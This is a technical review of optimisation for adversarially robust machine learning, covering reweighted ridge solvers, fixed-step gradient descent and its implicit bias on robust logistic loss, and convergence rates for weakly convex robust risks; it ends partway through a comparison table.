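The paper's update formulas leave out ε when computing Sᵢ. In this example, they lead to w = 0.6 even if we multiply the penalty by ε, as the paper does in its closed-form solution. The robust risk there is 1.483, compared with 1.471 at the true minimum. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) uses the identity with the correct factor of ε², and implementations of the linear method should include this factor too.

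### Near-zero terms and large matrices

The updates divide by |rᵢ| and |wⱼ|, some of which are often zero at the solution. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore replace each aⱼ with √(aⱼ² + τ), where τ is 10⁻²⁰ in their experiments. With this change, standard results guarantee convergence, and the solution tends to the exact one as τ shrinks. Weights that should be zero come out extremely small instead, so getting a sparse model requires rounding them. Ribeiro and colleagues give no convergence rate for the reweighting itself and say only that it usually needs few iterations.

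Most of the work goes into the ridge problems. Let X be the matrix of inputs, and let C and Γ be diagonal matrices containing the cᵢ and γⱼ. There are two equivalent formulas for the solution:

w = (XᵀCX + Γ)⁻¹XᵀCy = Γ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΓ⁻¹Xᵀ + C⁻¹)⁻¹y

The left one inverts a d × d matrix and suits data with more examples than features. The right one inverts an n × n matrix and suits genetic data, where there may be 100 times as many features as examples.

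When n and d are both large, the paper uses the conjugate gradient method to solve each ridge problem approximately. The method needs only products with X and Xᵀ, which take about nd operations each, and it can start from the previous w. An exact solution is unnecessary because the next update changes the problem. In one test, 100 iterations of this version brought the robust risk to within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent on the robust squared risk was still 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000 iterations, though each of its iterations required a similar number of gradient evaluations.

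### Speed on wheat genomes

The main demonstration uses 504 wheat lines with 55,067 genetic features each. The reweighted ridge method finished in under 5 minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day.

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of operations per iteration. They estimate about 4n(n + d)² for CVXPY's default solver and the smaller of nd² and n²d for their method. For the wheat data, these estimates come to about 6 trillion and 14 billion operations, a factor of about 445.

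Their measured run times, in seconds, show a smaller gap:

| Features | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK | Reweighted ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

At 30,000 features, the new method is about four times as fast as the default solver and 2.4 times as fast as MOSEK, which requires a licence. The default solver took 165 seconds at that size, so it should not need more than a day for 55,067 features, even if its time grew with the cube of the number of features. It probably failed on the full wheat data for some other reason, such as stalling or running short of memory, so the comparison with a whole day overstates how much the new method gains from better scaling. The paper doesn't report a run of MOSEK on the full problem.

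### Prediction with and without an attack

On the wheat data, robust regression with the default radius predicted about as well as a cross-validated lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same comparison on seven smaller datasets, using the original test data and the same data after an attack of radius 0.2. The table gives R² for ℓ∞ robust regression and the lasso. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

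| Dataset | Robust, no attack | Lasso, no attack | Robust, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Robust regression loses at most 0.05 without an attack and does better on every dataset under attack, by between 0.03 (diamonds) and 0.55 (abalone).

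This test is somewhat unfair to the lasso, because cross-validation chose its penalty for unperturbed data. On the diabetes data, where the two methods can produce almost the same weights, a lasso with a larger penalty would probably have done about as well. The practical advantage of robust regression is that the default radius gave reasonable results without tuning.

For classification, the default radius mostly performed about as well as standard logistic regression. It was significantly better only on a version of the wheat data with a yes-or-no trait.

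### Extension to kernel models

Linear models have limited accuracy however well we train them. On the house sales data, every well-tuned linear method had an R² of 0.68, while gradient boosting, a nonlinear method, reached 0.87. Kernel methods can fit nonlinear functions while keeping the optimisation convex. They map each input x to a long, possibly infinite list of features φ(x) and fit a function f that is linear in those features. A kernel function gives the inner products between feature lists, so the computer never has to write out the lists.

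If the adversary changes the input, the robust risk of a kernel model is still convex in f, but the inner problem is generally intractable. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues let the adversary change the features instead, by a vector of length at most ε. The model is linear in the features, so the robust squared loss has the familiar form

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm that belongs to the kernel. The same reweighting applies, and each update is a kernel ridge regression that takes about n³ operations.

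This loss is an upper bound on the loss under any input change that moves the features by at most ε. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−g‖x − x′‖²), the squared distance between two feature lists is 2 − 2exp(−g‖x − x′‖²). The bound therefore covers ℓ2 changes to the input up to a size of

√[(1/g) log(2/(2 − ε²))]

The paper's table has ε in place of ε² here, which overstates the protection when ε is below 1. With ε = 0.1 and g = 1, the guaranteed input radius is about 0.07, but the table's formula gives 0.23.

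Ribeiro and colleagues tested the kernel method on the abalone data. The table gives R² on the test set.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

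Training on feature perturbations protected the model better than training on input perturbations, even though the test attacks changed the inputs. The authors suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise. This is plausible, because a model that minimised the robust risk for these attacks should resist them on the training data at least as well as any other model of the same kind. The weaker result for input perturbations therefore probably reflects incomplete training or a small training radius, which the text gives as 0.05 and the table as 0.1.

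### Methods without derivatives

Derivative-free methods use only the values of the function they minimise. Nozawa, Poirion and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization*, study a method that estimates the slope in a random direction z from two values:

[F(w + μz) − F(w − μz)] / (2μ)

where μ is a small number. On average, this gives the gradient of a version of F with its kinks smoothed out. But each estimate covers only one direction, so reaching a gap of a takes O(d/a²) function values, while the subgradient method takes O(1/a²) steps.

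Nozawa and colleagues reduce the dependence on d by searching in a random m-dimensional subspace. Under extra assumptions, the complexity near the minimum is O(m²/a²), independent of d. However, m has to be of order 1/a², so the method improves on searching the whole space only when d is larger than about 1/a⁴. For a gap of 0.01, this is around 100 million features, ignoring constants. In their experiments on ordinary multi-class classification, the method eventually needed fewer iterations than searching the whole space, but generating the random matrices took up any time this saved.

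They also apply the method to a form of robust logistic regression in which the adversary adds the same perturbation δ to every example. The derivative is easy to compute for a linear model, although they describe it as difficult. The average loss depends on δ only through w·δ and is convex in w·δ, so it is largest when w·δ equals either ε‖w‖∗ or −ε‖w‖∗. We can evaluate the loss at both values and use a subgradient of the larger one, which takes about as much computation as the loss itself. Derivative-free methods are therefore useful for robust linear models only if the software returns losses without derivatives.

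## How does gradient descent with a fixed step behave on the robust loss?

Guarantees for subgradient methods usually assume that the step size shrinks or is chosen based on the planned number of steps. In practice, people often keep one step size throughout training. For linear classifiers with the robust logistic loss, we can work out what solution this training approaches and how long it takes.

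### The robust max-margin direction

A dataset is robustly separable if some linear classifier gives every training example a positive worst-case margin. On such a dataset, the robust logistic loss has no finite minimiser, so the weights grow without limit during training and only their direction can converge.

Usually many directions separate the data. The one that an algorithm approaches, although nothing in the objective singles it out, is called the algorithm's implicit bias. For robust training it is the robust max-margin direction u, the unit vector whose smallest worst margin over the dataset is as large as possible:

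u = argmax over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of minᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖∗)

Let γ be the margin that u achieves. The data are robustly separable exactly when γ is positive.

For ℓ2 perturbations, the penalty equals ε for every unit vector, so u is the ordinary max-margin direction, which a support vector machine also finds. For ℓ∞ perturbations, u generally differs from the max-margin direction. With a single example x labelled +1, we get u by moving every coordinate of x towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, and rescaling the result to length 1. For x = (2, 1), u is (0.89, 0.45) without an adversary, (0.95, 0.32) with ε = 0.5, and (1, 0) with ε = 1.5.

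### Convergence with very small steps

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the worst-case examples converges to the robust max-margin direction u. After t steps, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the iterate and u is O(log n / log t), so for fixed n the distance between the normalised iterate and u is O(1/√log t).

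The proof requires very small steps because its upper limit on the step size contains the factor exp(−ε√d), where d is the number of features, and another factor that shrinks towards zero as the attack norm approaches ℓ∞. Li and colleagues tested a dataset with two features, using the ℓq norm with q = 1,000 as a stand-in for ℓ∞. For this case, their formula permits a step of at most about 10⁻¹⁴⁸. They trained with a step of 0.1, and the direction converged in much the same way for both norms, so the algorithm itself does not seem to need such small steps.

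For ℓ2 perturbations, setting ε just below the ordinary maximum margin γ₂ speeds up convergence. The part of w perpendicular to u stays bounded, while the length of w is at least about log t / (γ₂ − ε), so w grows much faster when ε is close to γ₂. After T steps, the direction of w is within about 1/√T of u, ignoring logarithms. But this requires knowing γ₂ and T in advance, and ordinary training would reach the same direction anyway.

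### Convergence with any constant step

Feng and Paudice removed the limit on the step size for ℓ∞ perturbations. Part of their argument is short. A step of size η on the summed loss adds

η Σᵢ aᵢ (yᵢxᵢ − εs)

to the weights, where s contains the signs of the current weights and aᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)), with mᵢ the worst margin of example i. Since u·s is at most ‖u‖₁, every vector yᵢxᵢ − εs has an inner product of at least γ with u. So v, the component of w along u, grows by at least ηγ Σᵢ aᵢ in every step, whichever side of its kinks each weight is on.

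At least one example also has a worst margin of at most γv, so its aᵢ is at least exp(−γv)/2. Combining the two facts, exp(γv) rises by at least ηγ²/2 per step, which gives

v ≥ (1/γ) ln(1 + ηγ²t/2)

The harder part is to show that the component perpendicular to u grows no faster than ln ln t. Dividing this bound by ln t gives a distance to u of O(ln ln t / ln t), for any constant step. Feng and Paudice also obtain a robust loss of Õ(1/t), where Õ omits logarithmic factors.

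A dataset with two examples shows that no better rate holds in general. Both examples have the label +1, and they lie at (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with ε = 1/4. The robust max-margin direction is (1, 0). When both weights are positive, the worst-case margins are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. The first weight grows like 4 ln t. The second example keeps increasing w₂, but more and more slowly, so w₂ grows like 4 ln ln t. The error in direction is therefore about ln ln t / ln t, which is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion.

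This example depends on the second coordinate of the first point being exactly ε. If it were slightly smaller, the first point would push w₂ back down, w₂ would settle at a finite value, and the error would shrink like 1/ln t, which is faster but still slow.

### Faster ways to the same direction

Gradient descent is slow here because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by a measure of the loss, so the weights keep growing steadily. For this method with the exponential loss, exp(−margin), and ℓs perturbations, *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) bounds the gap between the margin of the normalised weights and the largest achievable margin. For 1 < s ≤ 2, the gap after T steps is O(log n / T).

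Adding Nesterov momentum improves this to O(log n / T²) for 1 < s ≤ 2 and gives O(log n / T) for every finite s above 2. The best earlier bounds for gradient descent were of order 1/√T for ℓ2 and 1/log T for other norms. For 1 < s ≤ 2, the rate with momentum matches the best known rate for training on unperturbed data, so these attacks need not slow training. For larger s, the proven rate is slower.

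The results do not cover ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. For 1 < s < ∞, the dual norm has a kink only at w = 0, and the weights stay away from that point after the first step. With ℓ∞ attacks, the weights can reach kinks repeatedly during training, because the best direction often has many zero weights.

### A dataset that defeats every step size

The Õ(1/t) bound holds for each fixed dataset, but its hidden constant depends on the data. Feng and Paudice show that this dependence can be severe. For every radius ε between 0 and 2 and every number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the ℓ∞-robust logistic loss at step T is at least ln(1 + ε/192) for every constant step size.

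The dataset contains a single example with label +1:

x = (2, 1/q, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small coordinates

The input has length √5 for every T, and its best robust margin is 2 − ε, so neither large inputs nor a small margin can explain the failure. Only the first coordinate exceeds ε, so u = (1, 0, …, 0) and every other weight should go to zero.

Training starts at w = 0, where the smallest subgradient has no contribution from the adversary, so the first step makes all the small weights slightly positive. The adversary then shifts each small coordinate from 1/q to 1/q − ε, which is negative, and the next step makes all the small weights negative. In response, the adversary shifts the coordinates the other way, and the following step pushes the weights back up. These oscillations matter because there are q² small weights, even though each does little harm alone.

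In a smaller version, ε = 1, η = 1 and q = 100, so the example has one coordinate of 2 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01.

| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Worst margin | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | −48.5 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.985 | −9,946.5 | 9,946.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.025 | −244.5 | 244.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.965 | −9,742.5 | 9,742.5 |
| 98 | 98 | −0.025 | −154.5 | 154.5 |
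| 99 | 99 | 0.985 | −9,652.5 | 9,652.5 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.005 | 49.5 | 3 × 10⁻²² |

The first weight improves the worst margin by only 1 per step, while the small weights lower it by between about 50 and 10,000. At step 100 the small weights happen to land close to zero, so the first weight finally outweighs them and the loss falls sharply.

Reducing η does not help, because it shrinks the first weight's progress and the oscillation in the same proportion. In the full construction, the first coordinate contributes at most 4ηT to the worst margin by step T, and the small coordinates contribute at most −ηεT²/2. The total is negative for every η, so the loss is large when η is large. When η is tiny, the weights barely move and the loss stays near its starting value.

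For ε = 1, the general lower bound ln(1 + ε/192) is only about 0.005, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. The proof gives a much larger bound for larger T. With ε = 1 and T = 10,000, no constant step size brings the loss at step T below about 0.67.

### Why both results hold

The lower bound is consistent with the Õ(1/t) rate because it fixes the number of steps T first and then builds a dataset that needs more than T steps to reach a low loss. If we instead fix the dataset and keep training, the loss goes to zero, as it did at step 100 in the small example. With ε = 1 and η = 1, the full construction reaches a low loss after about 4T² steps. The theorem rules out a single rate that holds for all datasets, even among those with bounded inputs and a good margin.

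The example works only if the dimension grows with T. With ε = 1, the smallest permitted T is 65, which already requires about 286 million features, and the adversary can overpower all but one of them. The general bound for the subgradient method also worsens with dimension, because it grows with the length of the subgradients, which here is roughly ε√d, or 4εT². The theorem therefore describes a worst case and does not predict behaviour on typical data. It also covers only constant steps and plain subgradients. The reformulation that moves the norm into a constraint keeps the small weights at exactly zero on this dataset, so they never oscillate.

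Feng and Paudice also prove that the loss on this dataset rises infinitely often during training. Late in training, consecutive steps are almost the same size. When the small weights go down and then up again, they end slightly higher than they began, because the small positive coordinates of x favour positive weights. Over these two steps, this increase lowers the worst margin by an amount proportional to εq − 1, while the first weight raises it by an amount proportional to (2 − ε)². The decrease is larger, so at least one of the two steps increases the loss. These rises occur between points where the loss is differentiable, so they do not depend on which subgradient the method picks at a kink.

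### Large steps without an adversary

Gradient descent with large steps behaves very differently on the ordinary logistic loss. Feng and Paudice compare their theorem with a 2024 result by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues on separable data. In that result, with a constant step of any size, the ordinary loss may go up and down at first, but after some point it only falls. Despite the early instability, choosing η in proportion to the planned number of steps T brings the loss to Õ(1/T²), compared with Õ(1/T) for a fixed small step.

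On the dataset from the negative theorem, the first step from zero without an adversary moves w to ηx/2. This gives a margin of 2.5η, because the squared length of x is 5. With η = 10, the ordinary loss is about 10⁻¹¹ after this step, but with the adversary, the same step makes the robust loss very large.

Gradient descent with a fixed step behaves differently on the robust loss than on the ordinary loss because the robust loss has kinks. As the ordinary loss falls, its gradient and curvature both shrink, so a step that was too long at first becomes safe. The robust loss also flattens as the margin grows, but the weights can oscillate across the kinks and keep the margin from growing.

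### Alternating best responses

Adversarial training is sometimes described as a game in which the adversary perturbs the data and the learner then fits the perturbed data. If the learner fits them completely before the adversary moves again, the game may never converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers with the hinge loss and a penalty on the squared length of the weights.

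A feature counts as non-robust if its average value in each class is within ε of zero. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in the class labelled +1 and −0.5 in the other, and ε = 1. If its weight is positive, the adversary shifts the averages to −0.5 and 0.5. The feature is now negatively correlated with the label, so the learner gives it a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the adversary shifts the averages to 1.5 and −1.5, and the learner makes the weight positive again.

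For a single point at 0.5 with label +1 and a penalty of 0.05w², the learner's best weight is −2 after the adversary moves the point to −0.5, and 2/3 after the adversary moves it to 1.5. The weight alternates between these two values forever, although the robust objective has its minimum at w = 0.

Gradient descent also jumps across the kink at zero in this example, but each jump is at most about 1.5η long, so a smaller step keeps the weight closer to the minimum. Best responses have no step size to reduce, because the learner minimises the loss for one fixed perturbation, even where moving that far makes the loss under a different perturbation much higher. Gradient descent updates the perturbation after every step, so for a linear model it always follows a subgradient of the robust loss, although a single step may raise that loss.

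Balcan and colleagues prove non-convergence for data with one robust feature and sufficiently many weakly predictive non-robust ones, when the penalty is strong enough. They also show that the game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium classifier is unique and gives no weight to non-robust features. Minimising the explicit robust objective also leads to a classifier that gives them no weight.

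In an experiment on 10,000 synthetic examples, the weights from alternating training kept fluctuating. The classifier had perfect accuracy on unperturbed data but zero robust accuracy. Training on the explicit objective was more stable.

Best responses, which refit the model completely in each round, can be slow even when they make progress. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier paper *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* showed that gradient updates can reach a given margin in exponentially fewer rounds than complete refitting. Ordinary adversarial training of neural networks usually takes one gradient step per attack, so the non-convergence theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem is more relevant to procedures that generate a fixed set of adversarial examples and then train on them for a long time.

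### Curvature during neural network training

For a smooth function, the curvature limits how large a step can be. On au²/2, gradient descent with step size η multiplies u by 1 − ηa at every step, so it diverges once the curvature a exceeds 2/η. In neural network training, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction in parameter space.

In ordinary training with full gradients, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. Cohen and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice looked for the same pattern in adversarial training. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with the squared loss. They generated the perturbations with FGSM, using ℓ∞ radii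 of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, which are smaller than the usual 8/255.

The sharpness rose at first, as in ordinary training. It then oscillated with a downward trend that took it well below 2/η. The same happened with ℓ2 attacks, with PGD in place of FGSM, with other sample sizes, and on a dataset of photographed house numbers. When the images were perturbed randomly rather than adversarially at every step, a convolutional network behaved much as in ordinary training, so a changing training set alone does not explain the decline.

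They measured the sharpness with the adversarial examples held fixed, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. This leaves out the curvature that arises when the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. If the attack finds the true maximum, the robust loss equals the loss on the fixed examples at the current parameters and is never below it elsewhere. The robust loss therefore curves upwards at least as much as the loss on the fixed examples, and its curvature is infinite at a kink.

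A measured sharpness below 2/η doesn't show that training has become stable. In the experiments, the adversarial loss began to oscillate at about the same time as the sharpness and kept oscillating as the sharpness fell. Kinks could cause this, since gradient descent with a fixed step can jump back and forth across the kink of |u| forever, even though |u| has no curvature on either side. The experiments do not establish that kinks are the cause in these networks.

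### A model with two parameters

To explain the falling sharpness, Feng and Paudice study a model with parameters a and b that predicts b(a + z) from an input z. The only training example has input 0 and target 0. They use the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. An adversary who can change the input by up to ε can make the prediction error as large as (|a| + ε)|b|.

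Without an adversary, the error is |ab|, and any point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a minimum. The curvature in the direction of a is b², and training starts with a large b. While b² is above 2/η, a oscillates and cannot converge to zero, and the oscillation reduces b. Once b² falls just below 2/η, a shrinks to zero and b stops changing. The final sharpness is close to 2/η, as at the edge of stability.

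The adversary removes these resting points. Even at a = 0, the error is ε|b|, so b keeps falling until it reaches zero. The robust loss also has a kink at a = 0 whenever b is not zero, and a ends up within order √η of it. The sharpness at the final point is (|a| + ε)², which is of order η + ε². With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, η + ε² is 0.02, far below the ordinary sharpness level of 2/η = 200.

This result concerns the curvature of the robust loss, but in this model that matches the curvature measured with the perturbation fixed, except at the kinks. The proof assumes a particular starting point, a small enough step and a path that never lands on a kink. The result suggests a plausible mechanism for the networks, in which the adversary keeps creating error where ordinary training would have stopped, and further training then moves the parameters to flatter regions. Feng and Paudice leave a general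 explanation to future work.

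## What can be guaranteed when the loss is also non-convex?

The robust risk of a neural network is non-convex as well as non-smooth, and no known method efficiently finds its global minimum in general. Theorists therefore look for stationary points, where the Clarke subdifferential contains zero. Every local minimum is stationary, but a stationary point can also be a saddle point or a local maximum.

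Even this goal requires assumptions, and the most useful is weak convexity. The robust risk is weakly convex whenever the ordinary loss has a Lipschitz gradient in the parameters. Let F(θ) be the robust risk and ρ its weak convexity constant, so that F(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. Suppose also that we can solve the inner problem exactly for any θ.

### Why a short subgradient is a poor test

On a smooth function, a small gradient is a reasonable sign that training can stop. This test fails near kinks. For example, the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 however close x is to the minimum. Deng and Gao (2026), in *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization*, use this example to justify testing instead whether there is a nearly stationary point close by.

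### The Moreau envelope

The Moreau envelope makes this test precise. For a number λ > 0, it is

F_λ(θ) = min over u of { F(u) + ‖u − θ‖² / (2λ) }

The point u that attains the minimum is the proximal point of θ, written θ̂. F is lower at θ̂ than at θ, and the squared-distance term keeps θ̂ close to θ.

For F(x) = |x|, the proximal point is 0 if |x| ≤ λ, and otherwise it is x moved towards zero by λ. Substituting these points gives

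- x²/(2λ) if |x| ≤ λ
- |x| − λ/2 if |x| > λ

This is the Huber function, which is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out. Its slope near zero is x/λ, which shrinks as x approaches the minimum.

If F is weakly convex and λ < 1/ρ, the expression inside the minimum is strongly convex in u. The proximal point is then unique, and the envelope is smooth with gradient

∇F_λ(θ) = (θ − θ̂)/λ

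Three facts follow from the definition:

- θ̂ is at distance λ‖∇F_λ(θ)‖ from θ.
- F(θ̂) ≤ F(θ).
- F has a subgradient at θ̂ no longer than ‖∇F_λ(θ)‖.

So if the envelope's gradient is small, θ is close to a point where F has a small subgradient. We call θ near-stationary with accuracy a if ‖∇F_λ(θ)‖ ≤ a for λ = 1/(2ρ). *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (Lei, 2023) uses the same measure for weakly convex learning problems.

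A small non-convex example shows what the measure can and can't detect. Take the artificial loss δ(θ² − 1), where the adversary chooses δ between −1 and 1. The robust loss is |θ² − 1|, with minima at the kinks θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a local maximum at θ = 0. It is weakly convex with ρ = 2, so λ = 1/4. For positive θ up to 1.5, the envelope is

- 1 − 2θ² if θ ≤ 0.5, with proximal point 2θ
- 2(θ − 1)² if 0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 1.5, with proximal point 1

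At θ = 1.01, the robust loss has slope 2.02, although the minimum is only 0.01 away. The envelope's slope there is 0.04. But the envelope's slope is equally small in magnitude, −0.04, at θ = 0.01, next to the local maximum. Near-stationarity therefore does not guarantee a good model.

### The rate of the subgradient method

Each step of training with the stochastic subgradient method picks a random training example, finds a worst-case perturbation, and moves θ by −αv, where v is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation and α is the step size. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) proved the first convergence rate for this method on weakly convex functions in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4)) on weakly convex functions*.

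Let L² bound the average squared length of v, and let R bound the initial value of F_λ minus the minimum of F. With the best constant step size for k steps, a randomly chosen iterate satisfies

E‖∇F_λ(θ)‖² ≤ 4√(ρRL²/k)

The gradient's length is therefore O(k^(−1/4)), and reaching accuracy a takes at most about 16ρRL²/a⁴ steps. If ρ, R and L are all 1, this is 160,000 steps for a = 0.1 and 1.6 billion for a = 0.01.

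The proof follows the envelope instead of F itself:

1. Let θ̂ be the proximal point of the current θ. After a step to θ⁺, the envelope is at most F(θ̂) + ρ‖θ⁺ − θ̂‖², because θ̂ is one of the candidates in the minimum that defines F_λ(θ⁺).
2. Expanding the square shows that, on average, the envelope changes by at most −2ρα v̄·(θ − θ̂) + ρα²L², where v̄ is the average of v over the training examples and so a subgradient of F.
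3. Weak convexity gives v̄·(θ − θ̂) ≥ F(θ) − F(θ̂) − (ρ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². Since θ̂ minimises a strongly convex function, F(θ) − F(θ̂) is at least (3ρ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². The inner product is therefore at least ρ‖θ − θ̂‖², which equals ‖∇F_λ(θ)‖²/(4ρ).
4. Combining these bounds gives

E[F_λ(θ⁺)] ≤ F_λ(θ) − (α/2)‖∇F_λ(θ)‖² + ρα²L²

5. Adding up this inequality over k steps bounds the average of ‖∇F_λ‖² by 2R/(αk) + 2ραL². The step size α = √(R/(ρL²k)) makes the two terms equal and gives the stated rate.

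The earlier distance argument can fail for weakly convex losses because the minimiser may be too far away. Step 3 shows that the proximal point is always close enough for the argument to work.

### What the rate means for adversarial training

The theorem allows v to be the gradient at any worst-case perturbation, because every such gradient is a subgradient of the robust loss. As Latorre and colleagues pointed out, a step against this gradient can raise the robust loss, however short the step is. The rate still holds because, by step 4, the envelope falls on average whenever ‖∇F_λ‖² exceeds 2ραL², even if the robust loss rises.

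The jump bound 2L_zε does not appear in the rate. The radius affects the rate only through ρ, L and R. A larger radius can increase these constants because they must hold for all inputs in a larger ball. The kinks the adversary introduces therefore do not worsen the order of the rate. Davis and Drusvyatskiy point out that the rate matches the guarantee for stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex functions.

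The guarantee holds only for a randomly chosen iterate, not the last one, and checking whether a particular iterate is near-stationary requires computing its proximal point. For neural networks, the constants may be finite only on a bounded region of parameters. The theorem covers a version of the method that projects θ back onto a convex region after every step, but it does not give the size of the constants there.

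In the example |θ² − 1|, a constant step size of 0.01 makes θ jump back and forth within about 0.02 of the minimum at 1. The slope of the robust loss stays near 2 in size, while the envelope's slope stays below about 0.08. A smaller step size would reduce the envelope's slope but leave the robust loss's slope near 2.

### Proximal-point methods

A proximal-point method replaces θ by its proximal point and repeats. Since θ̂ = θ − λ∇F_λ(θ), this is gradient descent on the envelope with step size λ. In practice, the method has two loops:

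1. Fix the current parameters θₖ as a centre.
2. Minimise F(θ) + ρ‖θ − θₖ‖² approximately with subgradient steps, finding new worst-case perturbations at each step.
3. Make the result the new centre and return to step 1.

The problem in step 2 is strongly convex, so the subgradient method can get close to its minimum despite the kinks. In the example |θ² − 1| with λ = 1/4, exact proximal steps from θ = 0.1 lead to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1. The method never moves from θ = 0, because this local maximum is its own proximal point.

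The total work is the number of centres times the number of subgradient steps needed to find each one. Each new centre lowers F by at least ρ times the squared distance moved, and this distance is ‖∇F_λ‖/(2ρ). So if F starts at most Δ above its minimum, about ρΔ/a² centres are enough, ignoring constants. Finding each one accurately enough takes about L²/a² subgradient steps. The total is therefore about ρΔL²/a⁴ steps, the same order as for the plain subgradient method.

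Davis and Drusvyatskiy compare their result with an earlier method, the proximally guided subgradient method, which has a similar guarantee. They find it perhaps surprising that the simpler method they analyse does as well, since it never computes a proximal point.

### A matching lower bound

Li and Pan (2026), in *Optimal Oracle Complexity for Weakly Convex Optimization*, prove that no method can improve on this order in general if it learns about F only through its values and subgradients. For every such method and every sufficiently small a, some weakly convex function requires at least

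2⁻²⁹ ρL²Δ/a⁴

queries. The bound holds even if the method uses randomness and even if each query returns the value of F and its entire subdifferential. Combining the gradients of several worst-case perturbations, as Latorre and colleagues do, therefore cannot improve the worst-case order. It may still help on particular problems.

The hard function consists of about ρΔ/a² blocks with about L²/a² coordinates each. Each block contains a maximum of linear functions, arranged so that a query reveals at most one new coordinate. A block becomes active only after the method has made enough progress in the previous one, so the method has to work through the blocks in order. The number of blocks and the number of coordinates per block match the two factors in the estimate for the proximal-point method.

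However, the constants in the two bounds are far apart. With ρ = L = Δ = 1, the lower bound applies only for a up to 1/512, and at a = 1/512 it is 128 queries. The upper bound at the same accuracy is about a trillion steps. The theorem therefore determines how the number of steps grows as a shrinks, but does not give a useful estimate for any particular training run. It also requires a function with at least as many parameters as the product of the two factors.

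### Smoothing methods

A method can be faster if it uses more information about F than its values and subgradients. Smoothing methods replace F with a computable smooth approximation.

Suppose the adversary has a finite list of m possible perturbations for each example. The robust loss is then the largest of m losses g(θ, δ₁), …, g(θ, δₘ). A standard approximation is

φ_η(θ) = η log[ (1/m) Σⱼ exp(g(θ, δⱼ)/η) ]

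where η > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. The approximation is never above the robust loss and is at most η log m below it. Its gradient is a weighted average of the m gradients, with weights proportional to exp(g(θ, δⱼ)/η), so perturbations that are nearly tied for worst get similar weights. In the example |θ² − 1|, the two perturbations 1 and −1 are enough. With η = 0.01, the slope at θ = 1.001 falls from 2.002 to about 0.4, and at θ = 1 it is zero.

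Deng and Gao give general conditions under which a near-stationary point of such an approximation is also near-stationary for F. The accuracy depends on the square root of the approximation error, so accuracy a requires an error of about a², and hence η of about a². The curvature of φ_η grows like 1/η, so ordinary gradient descent on it would take about 1/a⁴ steps, which is no improvement.

Their method is faster because only the upward curvature grows. The downward curvature stays bounded by the weak convexity constant, whatever η is. The method has three parts:

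1. Choose η of about a² and replace F by its smooth approximation.
2. Add a squared distance from the current centre, which makes the problem strongly convex.
3. Solve this problem approximately with accelerated gradient descent, move the centre to the result, and repeat from step 2.

There are still about 1/a² centres, but acceleration reduces the gradient steps for each from about 1/a² to about 1/a, so the total is O(1/a³). This does not contradict the lower bound, because the smooth approximation uses the losses and gradients at perturbations that are not currently the worst, and these are not part of F's subdifferential.

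The table compares how the number of steps grows as a shrinks. A step is one gradient computation, either on the full training set or on one random example.

| Objective | Full training set | One random example |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, non-convex | 1/a² | 1/a⁴ |
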